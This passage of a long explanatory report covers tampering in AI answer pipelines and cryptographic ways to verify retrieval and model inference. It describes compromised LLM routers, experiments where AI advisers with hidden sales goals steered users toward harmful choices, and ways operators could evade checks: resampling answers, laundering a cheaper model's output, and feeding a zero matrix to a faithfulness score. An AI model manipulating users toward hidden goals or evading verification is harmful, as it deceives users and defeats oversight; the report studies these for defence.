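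Attackers can also take control of a router whose operator is honest. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular program for running a router, and used them to steal credentials. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the malicious code had access to every request and response on the affected systems. Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Liu and colleagues describe a trick that made computers install the wrong package, while Crosley traces the attack to a stolen key for publishing new versions.

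Unlike RAG operators, these routers don't choose the documents or run the search, and the ones caught altering replies appear to have been trying to take over computers rather than slant answers. But a RAG operator that rents a model through a router sends that router the full prompt, including the retrieved passages. The router could delete the independent fee comparison from the investment example before the prompt reached the model, or soften the finished answer afterwards. The study shows that some intermediaries abuse this kind of access, but not that any edited passages or prose. It counted only altered commands, so it would not have recorded a rewritten sentence.

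Liu and colleagues found no major model provider that signed its responses in a way that would let customers detect such changes. They propose a signature that covers the model's name and the commands it wrote, but a router could still copy secrets out of the request.

### Whether hidden steering works on people

Evidence on how many users change their minds comes from experiments, not from the cases above. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with one of three AI advisers. One was neutral, one had a hidden objective, and one had a hidden objective plus a set of psychological tactics. On the financial decisions, 35.8% of people shifted towards harmful options after talking to the neutral adviser, compared with 62.3% for the adviser with only a hidden objective and 59.6% for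 the one that also had the tactics.

The tactics therefore added nothing measurable, which suggests that an operator needs little skill to steer people this way. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 619,600 replies from models, many with hidden business goals, summarises the 2026 version of the trial. According to that summary, the odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, and participants still rated the advisers as helpful. A user's satisfaction is therefore a poor sign of whether the advice was honest.

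People also have trouble noticing advertisements inside answers. *Ads that Talk Back* included a test with 179 people, who struggled to spot product placements in a chatbot's replies and rated replies with unlabelled advertising more highly. Once told about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive. Similarly, participants in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues rarely identified the promoted titles.

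Research on search engines raised the same concern a decade earlier. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (2015), Epstein and Robertson ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Ranking pages favourable to one candidate at the top of the search results increased the number of people who preferred that candidate by 20% or more, and many participants did not notice the bias. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the work in 2017 and found a shift of 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in a comparable earlier experiment. A detailed warning about the bias reduced the shift to 13.8%.

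Largely the same team ran that replication, and a later test by other researchers complicates the explanation. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people results that were balanced overall but ranked in different orders. The order had no measurable effect on how much their attitudes changed. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the pages they had opened.

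If that is right, leaving sources out may matter more than reordering the rest, and a RAG system leaves out everything below the top k. However, none of these ranking experiments used a chatbot, so they don't measure the size of the effect when a model has already condensed the passages into one answer.

The commercial incentive to steer answers is growing as advertising moves into chat assistants. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some users in the United States. It said the advertisements would be labelled, kept separate from the answers, and have no influence on them. Users can check for the label, but they can't tell from an answer whether advertising influenced it. Businesses other than the large AI companies can also steer answers. Jiang and colleagues cite a count of more than 10,000 websites that use chatbot plugins from outside suppliers,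 many of them for customer service. Any of these sites could give its assistant a hidden sales goal, though the count doesn't show how many have.

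## Proving that the search was run honestly

If an operator searches fewer clusters than it promised or uses an old snapshot, the answer shows almost no sign of it. One remedy is to make the operator send each result with evidence that the client's software can check. Researchers first did this for keyword search, with methods that revealed part of the index to users. In 2026, several groups published zero-knowledge proofs for vector search that keep the index secret. The fastest takes under a second on a common test set of one million short embeddings. These proofs cover only the search, not how the operator chose its documents or what the model did with the passages.

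### Signed indexes for keyword search

*Authenticating the Query Results of Text Search Engines* (Pang and Mouratidis, 2008) describes an attacker who breaks into a patent search service and removes their own patents from the results to hide them from competitors. The attacker could also reorder the results or add fake patents. In the paper's design, a data owner builds and signs the index, then gives it to a search company that users don't have to trust.

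For each word, the index has a list of the documents that contain it, each with a weight for how prominent the word is in that document, sorted from highest weight to lowest. Leaving aside an adjustment for rare words, a document's score is the sum of its weights for the words in the query. A result is correct if its documents are in order of score and no omitted document scores higher than the last one included. The second condition is harder to check because it concerns documents that the user never receives.

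She could download the complete list for each word and work out the scores herself, but the lists can be long. In the collection of 172,961 documents that Pang and Mouratidis tested, the longest list had 127,848 entries. In their scheme, the search company therefore sends only the top of each list, with hashes that connect it to the owner's signature. The entries and hashes together form a verification object.

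Suppose a tenant searches for "notice" and "rent" and wants the two best documents. She receives the first three entries of each list:

- notice: A 0.30, C 0.22, B 0.20
- rent: B 0.25, D 0.21, A 0.20

A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.45. C has 0.22 for "notice" and isn't in the top three for "rent", so it can have at most 0.20 there and 0.42 in total. By the same reasoning, D can score at most 0.41, and a document in neither extract can score at most 0.40. The tenant can therefore be sure that A and B are the right answer without seeing the rest of either list.

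She has also learned how prominent "notice" is in C and "rent" is in D, although neither document is in her results. A competitor could copy much of the index this way by sending thousands of queries. Pang and Mouratidis treat only the search company as a possible adversary, so they had no reason to hide the index from users.

*Verifying Search Results Over Web Collections* (2012) extended the idea to the web. A trusted crawler, a program that gathers web pages, signs the collection, and the search engine then returns a proof with the results of each keyword search. The scheme still depends on an honest party to fix the collection, and there is no such party when a RAG operator gathers its own documents.

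Later researchers built verification objects for vector search, and these have the same weakness. Qiu and colleagues point out that the evidence is tied to the records the search accessed, so it can reveal which records those were. An operator with a licensed or paywalled collection would have good reason to refuse to provide it. The client's work also grows with the amount of evidence.

### The case for proof

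A zero-knowledge proof gives the client the same assurance without showing her the records. She can check it with only the published commitment, her question, the result and the proof, and an auditor or a court can repeat the check with the same items. None of them has to trust the operator or anyone else. Protected hardware also keeps the collection secret, but Qiu and colleagues object that it moves trust to the manufacturer and its attestation service. The hardware also has to run for every query, while an operator can produce a proof afterwards for just the result in dispute.

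Outside testers have to guess what an operator might be doing, so someone who looks for a sponsor's bonus may miss a reduced search budget. A proof rules out any deviation that would change the list, including one nobody has thought of, whether it came from a manager, a rogue employee or a software fault. It also covers the result the user actually received, so an operator can't get around it by treating testers better.

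Honest operators benefit too, because they can answer an accusation without disclosing their collections. Pang and Mouratidis note that users can also store the evidence and later show what a decision was based on. The newer proofs can be used the same way. For example, an investment adviser who relied on a search could keep the proof in the client's file.

The price is computing time, because the equations have to cover both branches of every choice. Take a program that picks one of two values, x₀ or x₁, depending on a test. In a proof, the choice looks like this:

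b(b − 1) = 0
y = (1 − b)x₀ + bx₁

The first equation forces b to be 0 or 1, and the second sets y to x₀ or x₁ accordingly. Sorting consists almost entirely of such choices, so sorting thousands of candidates inside a proof is very slow. In the newer systems, the operator sorts outside the proof and then proves that the sorted list is correct, which takes far fewer equations.

### Checking a top-2 list by hand

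Suppose five passages have these distances from a question: A 3, B 7, C 2, D 9 and E 5. The operator claims that C and A are the two closest. To prove it, the operator supplies all five pairs again with the winners first:

(C, 2), (A, 3), (B, 7), (D, 9), (E, 5)

The last three can be in any order. The client's software first checks that the new list contains the same pairs as the old one, which is called a multiset check. Number the passages from 1 to 5 and turn each pair into a single code by adding ten times the distance to the passage's number. The original pairs become 31, 72, 23, 94 and 55. Then subtract each code from 100 and multiply the results:

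69 × 28 × 77 × 6 × 45 = 40,166,280

The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so an honest rearrangement gives the same product. If the operator had changed C's distance from 2 to 8 to push it out of the top two, C's code would be 83 and its factor 17, and the product would be 8,867,880.

The software then checks that C is no farther than A (2 ≤ 3) and that A, the last winner, is no farther than any of the losers (3 ≤ 7, 3 ≤ 9 and 3 ≤ 5). The last three are the boundary comparisons. If the operator had named A and E as the winners and left C among the losers, the product would still match, because all five pairs are there. But the comparison of E with C would fail, because 5 is greater than 2.

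The operator must not be able to predict the numbers 10 and 100, because it could then look for a false list with the same product. In practice, the software derives such numbers from data the operator has already fixed and draws them from an enormous range, so a false list has only a negligible chance of passing. A real proof also hides the distances and shows that the operator computed them from the committed index.

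### Proving a cluster search

V3DB, a system by Qiu and colleagues, applies this method to IVF-PQ, a search algorithm that groups embeddings into clusters and compresses them. Clusters normally differ in size, but the equations need a fixed size. The operator therefore sets a maximum size for every cluster, moves the overflow to the nearest clusters with room, and fills the remaining slots with dummy entries flagged as empty.

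One test used SIFT1M, a standard set of one million image descriptions of 128 numbers each. With 8,192 clusters of 256 slots, the index had about 2.1 million slots, more than half of them empty. The operator had to move 9,165 embeddings, less than 1% of the total.

The operator then commits to the snapshot. It hashes every slot with its position, its flag, its compressed embedding and the item that users would receive. It builds a Merkle tree for each cluster, hashes each cluster's root with the cluster's centre, and builds another Merkle tree from those hashes. It separately hashes the codebooks used for compression. The operator publishes the top root and the codebook hash, and repeats the process whenever the collection changes.

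A query follows the five steps of an IVF-PQ search, and V3DB proves each of them. In the high-accuracy SIFT1M setting, this works as follows:

1. The proof recomputes the distance from the question to all 8,192 cluster centres.
2. The operator names the 64 nearest clusters, and the proof checks them in the same way as the top-2 list.
3. The proof recomputes the tables of distances between the blocks of the question and the codebook entries.
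4. The operator supplies the table entries it used to score the 16,384 slots in those clusters. The proof shows that each entry occurs in the tables from step 3, and it gives empty slots a distance larger than any real one.
5. The operator names the k best items, and the proof checks them like the top-2 list.

The proof must also show that these numbers come from the published snapshot. Step 4 uses every slot of a visited cluster, so the proof can rebuild that cluster's root and check it against the top tree. This takes less work than checking each slot separately. The client sees none of the slots' contents except the items in her results.

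The operator returns the passages immediately and produces a proof only if someone challenges the result. When it answers, it doesn't know whether a challenge will follow, so every false answer carries some risk of getting caught. That risk depends on how often users challenge results.

The multiset method helps most in large searches. In the largest comparison, a version that sorted inside the proof took 527 seconds and used 747 GiB of memory, while the multiset version took 24 seconds and used 447 GiB. In a test with one visited cluster and one result, the multiset version was slightly slower, at 0.29 seconds against 0.27, because there was almost nothing to sort.

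Making the index provable had little effect on accuracy. On SIFT1M, recall@1 was 0.33 for both the provable index and an ordinary IVF-PQ index with the same settings. That is low, since the top result was the true nearest neighbour for only one query in three. The compression is severe, with each embedding reduced to 8 bytes. The true nearest neighbour was among the top 100 results for 96% of queries, so an ordinary system could fetch 100 items and reorder them by exact distance. V3DB's five steps don't include this reordering, which would need its own proof.

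### Proving a graph search

The first proof system designed for HNSW was Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *zkRAG*. Atlas, by Avramov and colleagues, also proves an HNSW search, but it rearranges the algorithm first to make the proof smaller. It proves that the result R for the question's embedding q came from a search of the graph G behind the published commitment c:

R = HNSW-Search(G, q)
c = Commit(G)

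The number of results k and the search width ef are public. Without the second equation, the operator could search any graph, including one made up for this question.

The operator commits to three tables, which hold the embeddings, the links in the upper layers of the graph, and the links in the bottom layer. The proof must show that the distance for every node the search examines comes from the embedding in the table, and that the links for every node it explores match those in the table. Each row in the link tables holds a node's complete list of neighbours, so the operator can't leave out a link that leads to an unwelcome passage.

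An HNSW search examines only a small part of the graph, but most lookup proofs take time proportional to the size of the whole table, which would cancel that advantage. Atlas uses cached quotients, in which the operator does the work that depends on the table's size once, in advance. After that, the time each proof takes depends on how much of the graph the search examined.

In the bottom layer, an ordinary HNSW search keeps one list of candidates still to explore and another of the ef closest nodes. The candidate list has no fixed length, which makes it awkward to represent in equations of a fixed size. Avramov and colleagues prove that the search does not need this list.

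In their example, ef is 2, the current best nodes are at distances 5 and 8, and the new neighbours are at 3, 7 and 9. If the search looks at 3 first, 3 replaces 8, and 7 is too far away to qualify. If it looks at 7 first, 7 replaces 8 and becomes a candidate, but 3 then replaces 7. In both cases, the final best nodes are 3 and 5. The leftover candidate at 7 has no effect, because the search stops before exploring a candidate farther away than all the best nodes.

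Atlas therefore uses one list of ef nodes and marks each as explored or unexplored. At every step, the operator takes the nearest unexplored node, merges all its neighbours into the list and keeps the ef closest. Much as in the hand example, the proof checks that the kept and discarded nodes together match the old list plus the neighbours, and that no discarded node is closer than the last one kept.

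The search also has to skip nodes it has already met, or the list would fill with copies. A dishonest operator could remove an unwelcome passage by falsely marking it as already met. To prevent this, the proof requires every node marked as already met to have appeared at an earlier step. It also requires that no node be counted as new more than once.

Searches vary in length, but the proof needs a fixed number of steps. Atlas joins the upper layers into a single graph, where moving down a layer is another link. It sets one step limit for that graph and another for the bottom layer. If a search finishes early, the remaining steps do nothing. If it reaches a limit, it continues with the best it has found so far. The limits are the same for every user, so the operator can't shorten one user's search.

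Avramov and colleagues tested limits on the number of steps in the bottom layer, set high enough for 95% of searches to finish. Compared with a limit set by the longest search, these limits cut 13% to 57% from the record that the operator has to prove. On the sets whose embeddings were already whole numbers, recall@1 stayed within 0.8 percentage points of the recall of an ordinary HNSW search. With the same settings, the bottom-layer limit rose only from 38 steps for one million embeddings to 44 for 100 million.

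### How long it takes and how accurate it is

*VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proves a cluster-based search and avoids proving the sort. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also uses clusters, but without compression, and computes exact distances for every item in the clusters it visits.

| System | Index | Collection | Proving time | Checking time | Accuracy | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
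| V3DB | IVF-PQ | 1 million embeddings of 128 numbers | 29.2 s | 6–11 ms in other tests | Recall@1 of 0.33 | 256 AMD cores |
| V3DB | IVF-PQ | 1 million of 960 | 263.9 s | 6–11 ms in other tests | Recall@1 of 0.10 | 256 AMD cores |
| VeriRAG | Compressed clusters | 37 GB of data | 96 s | 3 s | F1 of 46.9 on a smaller set (SQuAD) | 24 Intel cores |
| zkRAG | HNSW | 1 million of 128 | 50 s | – | That of the HNSW search it proves | One thread of an Intel processor |
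| VERIF | Uncompressed clusters | 32 million of 128 | 5.90 s | 0.62–1.48 s | Exact distances in the visited clusters | – |
| VERIF | Uncompressed clusters | 8 million of 768 | 11.57 s | 0.62–1.48 s | Exact distances in the visited clusters | – |
| Atlas | HNSW | 1 million of 128 | 0.80 s | 40 ms | Recall@1 above 0.90 | 96 AMD cores |
| Atlas | HNSW | 100 million of 128 | 1.98 s | 70 ms | Recall@1 above 0.90 | 96 AMD cores |
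| Atlas | HNSW | 1 million of 960 | 36.66 s | 1.94 s | Recall@1 above 0.90 | 96 AMD cores |

The rows are not directly comparable because the machines differ so much. Avramov and colleagues ran closer comparisons on hardware similar to each competitor's. On a single thread, with the same search settings, Atlas took 18.6 seconds and zkRAG took 51.5. Atlas was also 10 to 45 times faster than V3DB at each of V3DB's accuracy levels. Atlas reveals less than zkRAG, whose proofs disclose how many steps the search took in each layer.

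Atlas's own developers made those comparisons, and no independent group appears to have repeated them. They were not obviously unfair to V3DB, since they credited it with a recall@1 of up to 0.50 at 29.2 seconds, while Qiu and colleagues themselves report 0.33 for a setting that takes that long. V3DB has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, while Atlas, VeriRAG, zkRAG and VERIF are preprints.

Avramov and colleagues attribute the earlier systems' low accuracy to compression and to cluster searches that can't leave the clusters they first picked. VERIF removes the compression problem, but its search is still confined to the initial clusters. Its preprint dates from August 2026 and Atlas's comparisons don't include it, so it is unclear whether VERIF or Atlas is more accurate for the same proving time.

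Atlas's time depends little on the size of the collection. It rose only from 0.80 to 1.98 seconds when the collection grew from one million to 100 million embeddings, mostly because the larger collection needed a wider search to reach the same recall. The length of each embedding matters far more. Embeddings of 960 numbers took 36.66 seconds because they required both more arithmetic and a much wider search (an ef of 128 instead of 26). Atlas also rounds embeddings to 8-bit whole numbers, which by itself lowered recall@1 by up to 5.2 percentage points on the 960-number set.

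The headline figure of 0.80 seconds comes from short image descriptions, but text embeddings are usually longer, so a better guide for RAG is a test in which Avramov and colleagues combined Atlas with an ordinary text-embedding model and Qwen2-7B, a small open language model from 2024. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. With the widest search they tried, each proof took 13.3 seconds. The system scored 73.6 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, 70.0 and 71.6 on two versions of the trivia set TriviaQA, and 45.6 on a harder set with about 30 million passages.

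They then compressed each embedding to 128 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most. This cut the proving time to 4.3 seconds but lowered F1 by 3.5 to 6.1 points, depending on the question set. This noticeable loss would affect every answer if the operator served all users from the compressed index. In the same test, Atlas scored 60.3 on SQuAD with a proof that took 2.5 seconds, while VeriRAG scored 46.9 and took 6.6 seconds. On the smaller TriviaQA set, Atlas scored 51.3 and took 3.2 seconds, while VeriRAG scored 41.1 and took 38.7 seconds.

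V3DB's text results come from MS MARCO, a set of 8.8 million web passages with real search queries. With its more accurate setting, V3DB ranked the relevant passage in the top ten for 36.0% of queries, compared with 36.1% for an ordinary index of the same kind. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 126 seconds with this setting and 60 seconds with the faster one, which ranked the passage in the top ten for 34.4% of queries.

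An operator that pays for proofs has a reason to choose a weaker search. On SIFT1M, reducing the number of clusters from 8,192 to 1,024 cut V3DB's proving time from 29.2 to 6.4 seconds but lowered recall@1 from 0.33 to 0.29. Both settings give valid proofs, so a user would have to compare the published settings to know how good a search she was getting.

The proving times exclude the time needed to prepare the index. For Atlas, preparing one column of the embedding table on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor took 9.6 seconds for one million embeddings and 1,411 seconds for 100 million. A table for vectors of 128 numbers has 129 columns, including one for the node's number. At those rates, preparing the whole table would take about 21 minutes for one million embeddings and a little over two days for 100 million, though several processors could share the work.

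Avramov and colleagues treat this as work done once per index. But an operator that rebuilds its index every day, such as a news service, would have to repeat much of it each time. If it can't keep up, it must either give provable answers from an old snapshot or unproved answers from a new one. V3DB has a smaller version of this problem. On the embeddings of 960 numbers, the time to build the index rose from 342 to 4,543 seconds, partly because the overflow had to be moved between clusters.

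### What the proofs leave out

Neither V3DB nor Atlas hides the question from the operator. An investment service could therefore prove that it searched honestly for a customer worried about fees and still sell the information that she had asked about them. *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines verification with encrypted search.

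Both proofs also take the question's embedding as given. A client with access to the embedding model can compute it herself. But she can't compute embeddings for documents she never receives, and the operator could have committed to a misleading embedding for one of them.

The client also needs a way to check that the text the model reads matches the embeddings in the search result. In V3DB, the commitment covers the item returned to the user, which can be the passage or a hash of it. Atlas proves a statement about a set of embeddings, so an operator would have to bind each embedding to its passage separately, for instance with a Merkle tree. Without that binding, the operator could prove that passage A was the closest match and give the model a different text under A's name.

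The proofs do not cover reranking, so they would not reveal a bonus added at that stage for the fund manager's brochure. If the client received both the proven list and the final one, she could see that the brochure had moved up, but this would not prove a bonus, because a good reranker also moves passages. An operator could prove that it applied a simple published formula, using the same kind of comparisons that V3DB already uses. A neural reranker would need a proof of model inference, which takes much more computation.

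Proofs also require some trust. Atlas uses KZG commitments, whose public parameters come from a setup that involves a secret number. Anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. Large groups usually carry out such a setup together, and it is secure if at least one member destroys their share of the secret. V3DB's proofs rely on hash functions and need no such setup.

The equations in both systems also have to be complete. If a programmer forgot the rule about nodes that the search has already visited, Atlas would accept proofs of a search from which the operator had removed a passage. So although anyone can run the proof software, users depend on experts who have examined it.

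An operator can refuse to answer or to produce a proof. A client who gets no proof knows that the result is unverified, but she has no evidence that it is wrong. The operator could plausibly blame a technical problem, since producing a proof needed 447 GiB of memory in V3DB's largest test. A contract could set a deadline and treat a missing proof as a breach, but someone would have to enforce it.

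## Proving how the prompt was built and which model answered

In the fund example, the operator could prove that it searched honestly and then drop passage A from the prompt, or add an instruction to play down fees. To rule this out, the operator has to prove every step from the search result to the answer. Researchers have built proofs for the main steps, but most cover only one step. Proving that a particular model produced the answer usually takes the longest, about a minute and a half for a mid-sized model and a few thousand words of text.

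### The whole statement

Before it answers any questions, the operator publishes commitments to the snapshot G, a prompt template T and the model's weights W, which are the numbers that the model learned in training. The template contains the system prompt and has slots for the passages, the conversation and the question. For each answer y, the operator then proves that it knows a snapshot, a template and weights that match the commitments and satisfy:

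e = Embed(q)
(i₁, …, i_k) = Search(G, e)
p_j = Text(G, i_j) for each result
s = Rerank(q, p₁, …, p_k)
x = Tokenise(T(s, h, q))
y = F(W, x, r)

Here q is the question, h is the conversation so far, s is the final list of passages, x is the prompt as the model reads it, and r is the randomness used to choose words. The client knows q, h, r and y, and everything else can stay secret. The last line is the definition of verifiable inference that Solberg (2026) uses in *Sable*. Avramov and colleagues prove the second line and point out that a proof of inference could complement their proof.

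The search proof and the proof of the model's answer also have to refer to the same commitment to the passages. Otherwise, the operator could combine a valid proof that the search returned passages A, B and C with a valid proof that the model answered from B, C and D.

### From the search result to the answer

Even if the snapshot binds each passage's text to its embedding, this doesn't prove that the embedding was computed from that text. The operator could give passage A the embedding of an article about gardening, and an honest search for fund fees would never find it. The operator could rule this out by proving that it ran the embedding model on every passage. If each proof took one second, a million passages would take more than eleven days of computing for each new snapshot. An auditor with access to the collection could recompute the embeddings much faster.

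A neural reranker needs a separate proof of inference for every passage it scores, and a model that rewrites the question before the search needs one too.

The template has to settle every detail of the prompt, including the number and order of passages and what to cut if the text is too long. The software then converts the prompt into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. Some special tokens mark where the operator's instructions end and a document or a user's message begins. If the operator could supply any list of tokens, it could make the model read part of the fund manager's brochure as an instruction. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) therefore converts instructions, documents and messages separately, and lets only the template produce the special tokens.

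The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the next word could be "high" with probability 0.6, "typical" with 0.3 or "low" with 0.1. The software lays these probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and draws a number in that range, so 0.72 selects "typical". A proof can show that the number drawn selects that token, but an operator that controls the draws could run the model many times and keep the answer it liked best. If one in 20 correctly generated answers left out the average fee, 45 attempts would give the operator a 90% chance of getting at least one.

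Sable generates its draws from a seed, a starting number that depends on a value sent by the client. Song's design doesn't stop the operator from trying again with a different value of its own. Even with a fixed seed, an extra space in the prompt could change the answer and give the operator another attempt, so the template has to specify every character.

The commitment to the weights is more informative for an open model than for a closed one. Anyone can download Qwen2.5-32B, compute Sable's commitment to it and confirm that this is the model the operator promised. For a closed model, the commitment shows only that the same model wrote every answer. The developer could still have trained that model to favour a sponsor. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) addresses part of this problem with a proof that links a model to an approved training dataset, but it doesn't prove the inference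 itself.

### How a proof of inference works

A language model spends most of its computing time multiplying large matrices, or tables of numbers. It is much quicker to check such a product than to compute it. Suppose the operator claims that A × B = C, where the rows of each matrix are:

A: (1, 2), (3, 4)
B: (5, 6), (7, 8)
C: (19, 22), (43, 50)

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and uses them to weight and add the columns of B and of C. B gives 5 + 60 = 65 and 7 + 80 = 87. Multiplying A by these gives 65 + 174 = 239 and 195 + 348 = 543. C gives 19 + 220 = 239 and 43 + 500 = 543, so the claim passes. If the operator had changed the 22 to 21, C would have given 229 instead of 239, and the check would have failed. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than repeating the calculation.

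The client can't do this herself because she doesn't have the weights. Many proof systems therefore use a related method called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about one random combination of the entries in each matrix. Sable works backwards from the answer, reducing a claim about each layer's output to a claim about its input, which is the previous layer's output, until it reaches the prompt. The operator proves the claims about the weights against the published commitment.

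Some steps, such as turning the model's scores into probabilities, are not multiplications. For these, the operator shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table, much as V3DB does for its distances.

The proof also works only if the same input always gives exactly the same output. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers, which are rounded differently depending on the hardware and on which other requests the machine is handling. Solberg notes that a single different token can change all the later ones. The newer systems avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, and the operator has to serve that version to users.

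The conversion affects the answers. For Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg found that the whole-number version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two Qwen3 models, scores on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals'.

### How long it takes

*zkLLM* (2024) was an early system for proving runs of large models. It took 388 seconds to prove a run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues proved a run of the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested another system, DeepProve, on three sizes of GPT-2.

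Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures that an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second.

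| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | – | About 22 s on a CPU | – | – | Yes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 | 526 s on 32 CPU threads | – | – | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | – | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 | About 9 s per request, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Yes |
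| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 | 398 s | – | – | No |

FlashProve's 9 seconds is an average over a batch of 24, which takes almost four minutes in total. FlashProve and Sable each ran on a single graphics processor, and the figures for both come from their own developers.

FlashProve's 1,024-token limit leaves room for a short system prompt and perhaps two passages. By default, each proof covers only one token of the reply. Solberg, who developed a competing system, notes that FlashProve can also check every token, but by a looser standard, and that it would accept a reply the operator had cut short.

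Adding FlashProve to an existing service would also be difficult. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test in which none of 192 replies from the ordinary version of the model matched the whole-number version's first choice at every position. An honest operator that kept serving the ordinary version would therefore fail the strict check.

Sable accepts longer prompts and covers the whole reply, including the random draws. But its proofs leak information about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. The client also needs to know the prompt, so Sable currently can't hide the passages or the system prompt from the client. Solberg presents it as a tool for auditors of open models. A 4,096-token proof costs about 6.4 cents.

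Proving the inference takes most of the time when the retrieval proof is fast. In the text-based tests by Avramov and colleagues, the slowest search proof took 13.3 seconds, about a seventh of Sable's time for 4,096 tokens, though on different hardware. The proofs differ far more in size. Atlas's proof for one million short embeddings is 16.5 kB, and Sable's is over 8,000 times larger. With a slower retrieval system, such as that of Lin and colleagues, proving the search can take as long as proving the inference.

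Much of the computation in inference goes to processing the retrieved passages. At Sable's rate, a 500-token passage adds about 11 seconds. An operator that pays for proofs therefore has a reason to send the model fewer or shorter passages, which could make the answers worse.

### Cheaper ways to check the model

A third party that has the weights can check an answer by running the model again with the same full prompt and seed. It therefore learns what the user asked and which passages the operator used. Because it knows what the prompt should have been, it can detect hidden instructions as well as a substituted model. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking models that run on many independent machines, lists undisclosed prompt changes for commercial purposes as one of the risks. The user has to trust that the third party is honest, or that at least one of several is.

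Two honest runs can differ slightly because of rounding, so the third party can't require an exact match. *TOPLOC* therefore has the operator record a compact fingerprint of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. Unlike an ordinary hash, the fingerprint changes only slightly when the activations differ slightly. The third party runs the model on the same prompt and answer and compares the resulting fingerprint with the operator's.

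Each TOPLOC fingerprint covers 32 tokens and takes 258 bytes, so a 1,000-token answer needs about 8 kB. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms. Those tests don't measure how well it detects changes that an operator designs to stay within TOPLOC's tolerance.

An operator could also have a cheap model write the answer and then run the promised model over the finished text to collect genuine fingerprints. Song calls this laundering. The trick saves money because a model can process a finished text much faster than it can generate one. To detect it, the checker also has to test whether the promised model, with the agreed seed, would have produced those tokens.

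Other methods let a client check part of the computation without having the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the operator commit to all the activations, then reveal the values and weights along one path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, the evidence was about 3.4 MB, and checking it took 12 milliseconds. A single path covers very little of the computation, so a small alteration would probably go undetected. Each check also reveals some of the weights. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts methods that let a provider run a model without seeing the user's input.

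Song's design uses a zero-knowledge proof to check a random sample of the computation, and allows for rounding so that the operator can keep serving the ordinary model. It checks the hidden prompt in full but samples the rest. The default setting uses 315 samples and guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. This works against an operator that switches to a cheaper model, because nearly everything is then wrong, but it would be of little use against one that changed "1.4%" to "0.4%" in the finished answer. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof.

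The design comes from a single independent researcher. The prototype is still slow, taking 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet proved that this version keeps secret data hidden.

### Proving a score for the answer

Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, prove much less than a full run of the model. They take the model's activations for the answer, average them into one vector v, and compare it with a vector d that represents the retrieved passages:

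D = √((v − d)ᵀ M (v − d))

The matrix M gives more weight to directions in which honest answers rarely differ from their passages. If D exceeds a set threshold, the system flags the answer as unsupported. In one example with a threshold of about 5.4, an answer that agreed with its source scored 3.2, and one that contradicted it scored 7.8.

On medical questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score ranked a supported answer ahead of an unsupported one 94.2% of the time. GPT-4o, which judged the same answers by reading them, did so 94.8% of the time. GPT-4o took about five seconds per answer, while the score took less than a millisecond. The score was less reliable when the passages supported only part of the answer, and the rate fell to between 82% and 86% on questions that required two sources.

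Yu and colleagues report that a zero-knowledge proof of the score takes another 11 milliseconds, but the proof they describe checks only the arithmetic. The operator supplies v, d and M as secret inputs, and neither of the proof's two equations checks that they came from a real run of the model. An operator could enter a matrix of zeros, which makes D zero, and prove that any answer is faithful. The score can help an honest operator find its own errors, but as described it does not protect against a dishonest one.

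Even a properly bound score would not reveal the manipulations in the fund example. If the operator removed A from the prompt, an answer based on B and the brochure would still be consistent with those passages.

### Letting the model company sign

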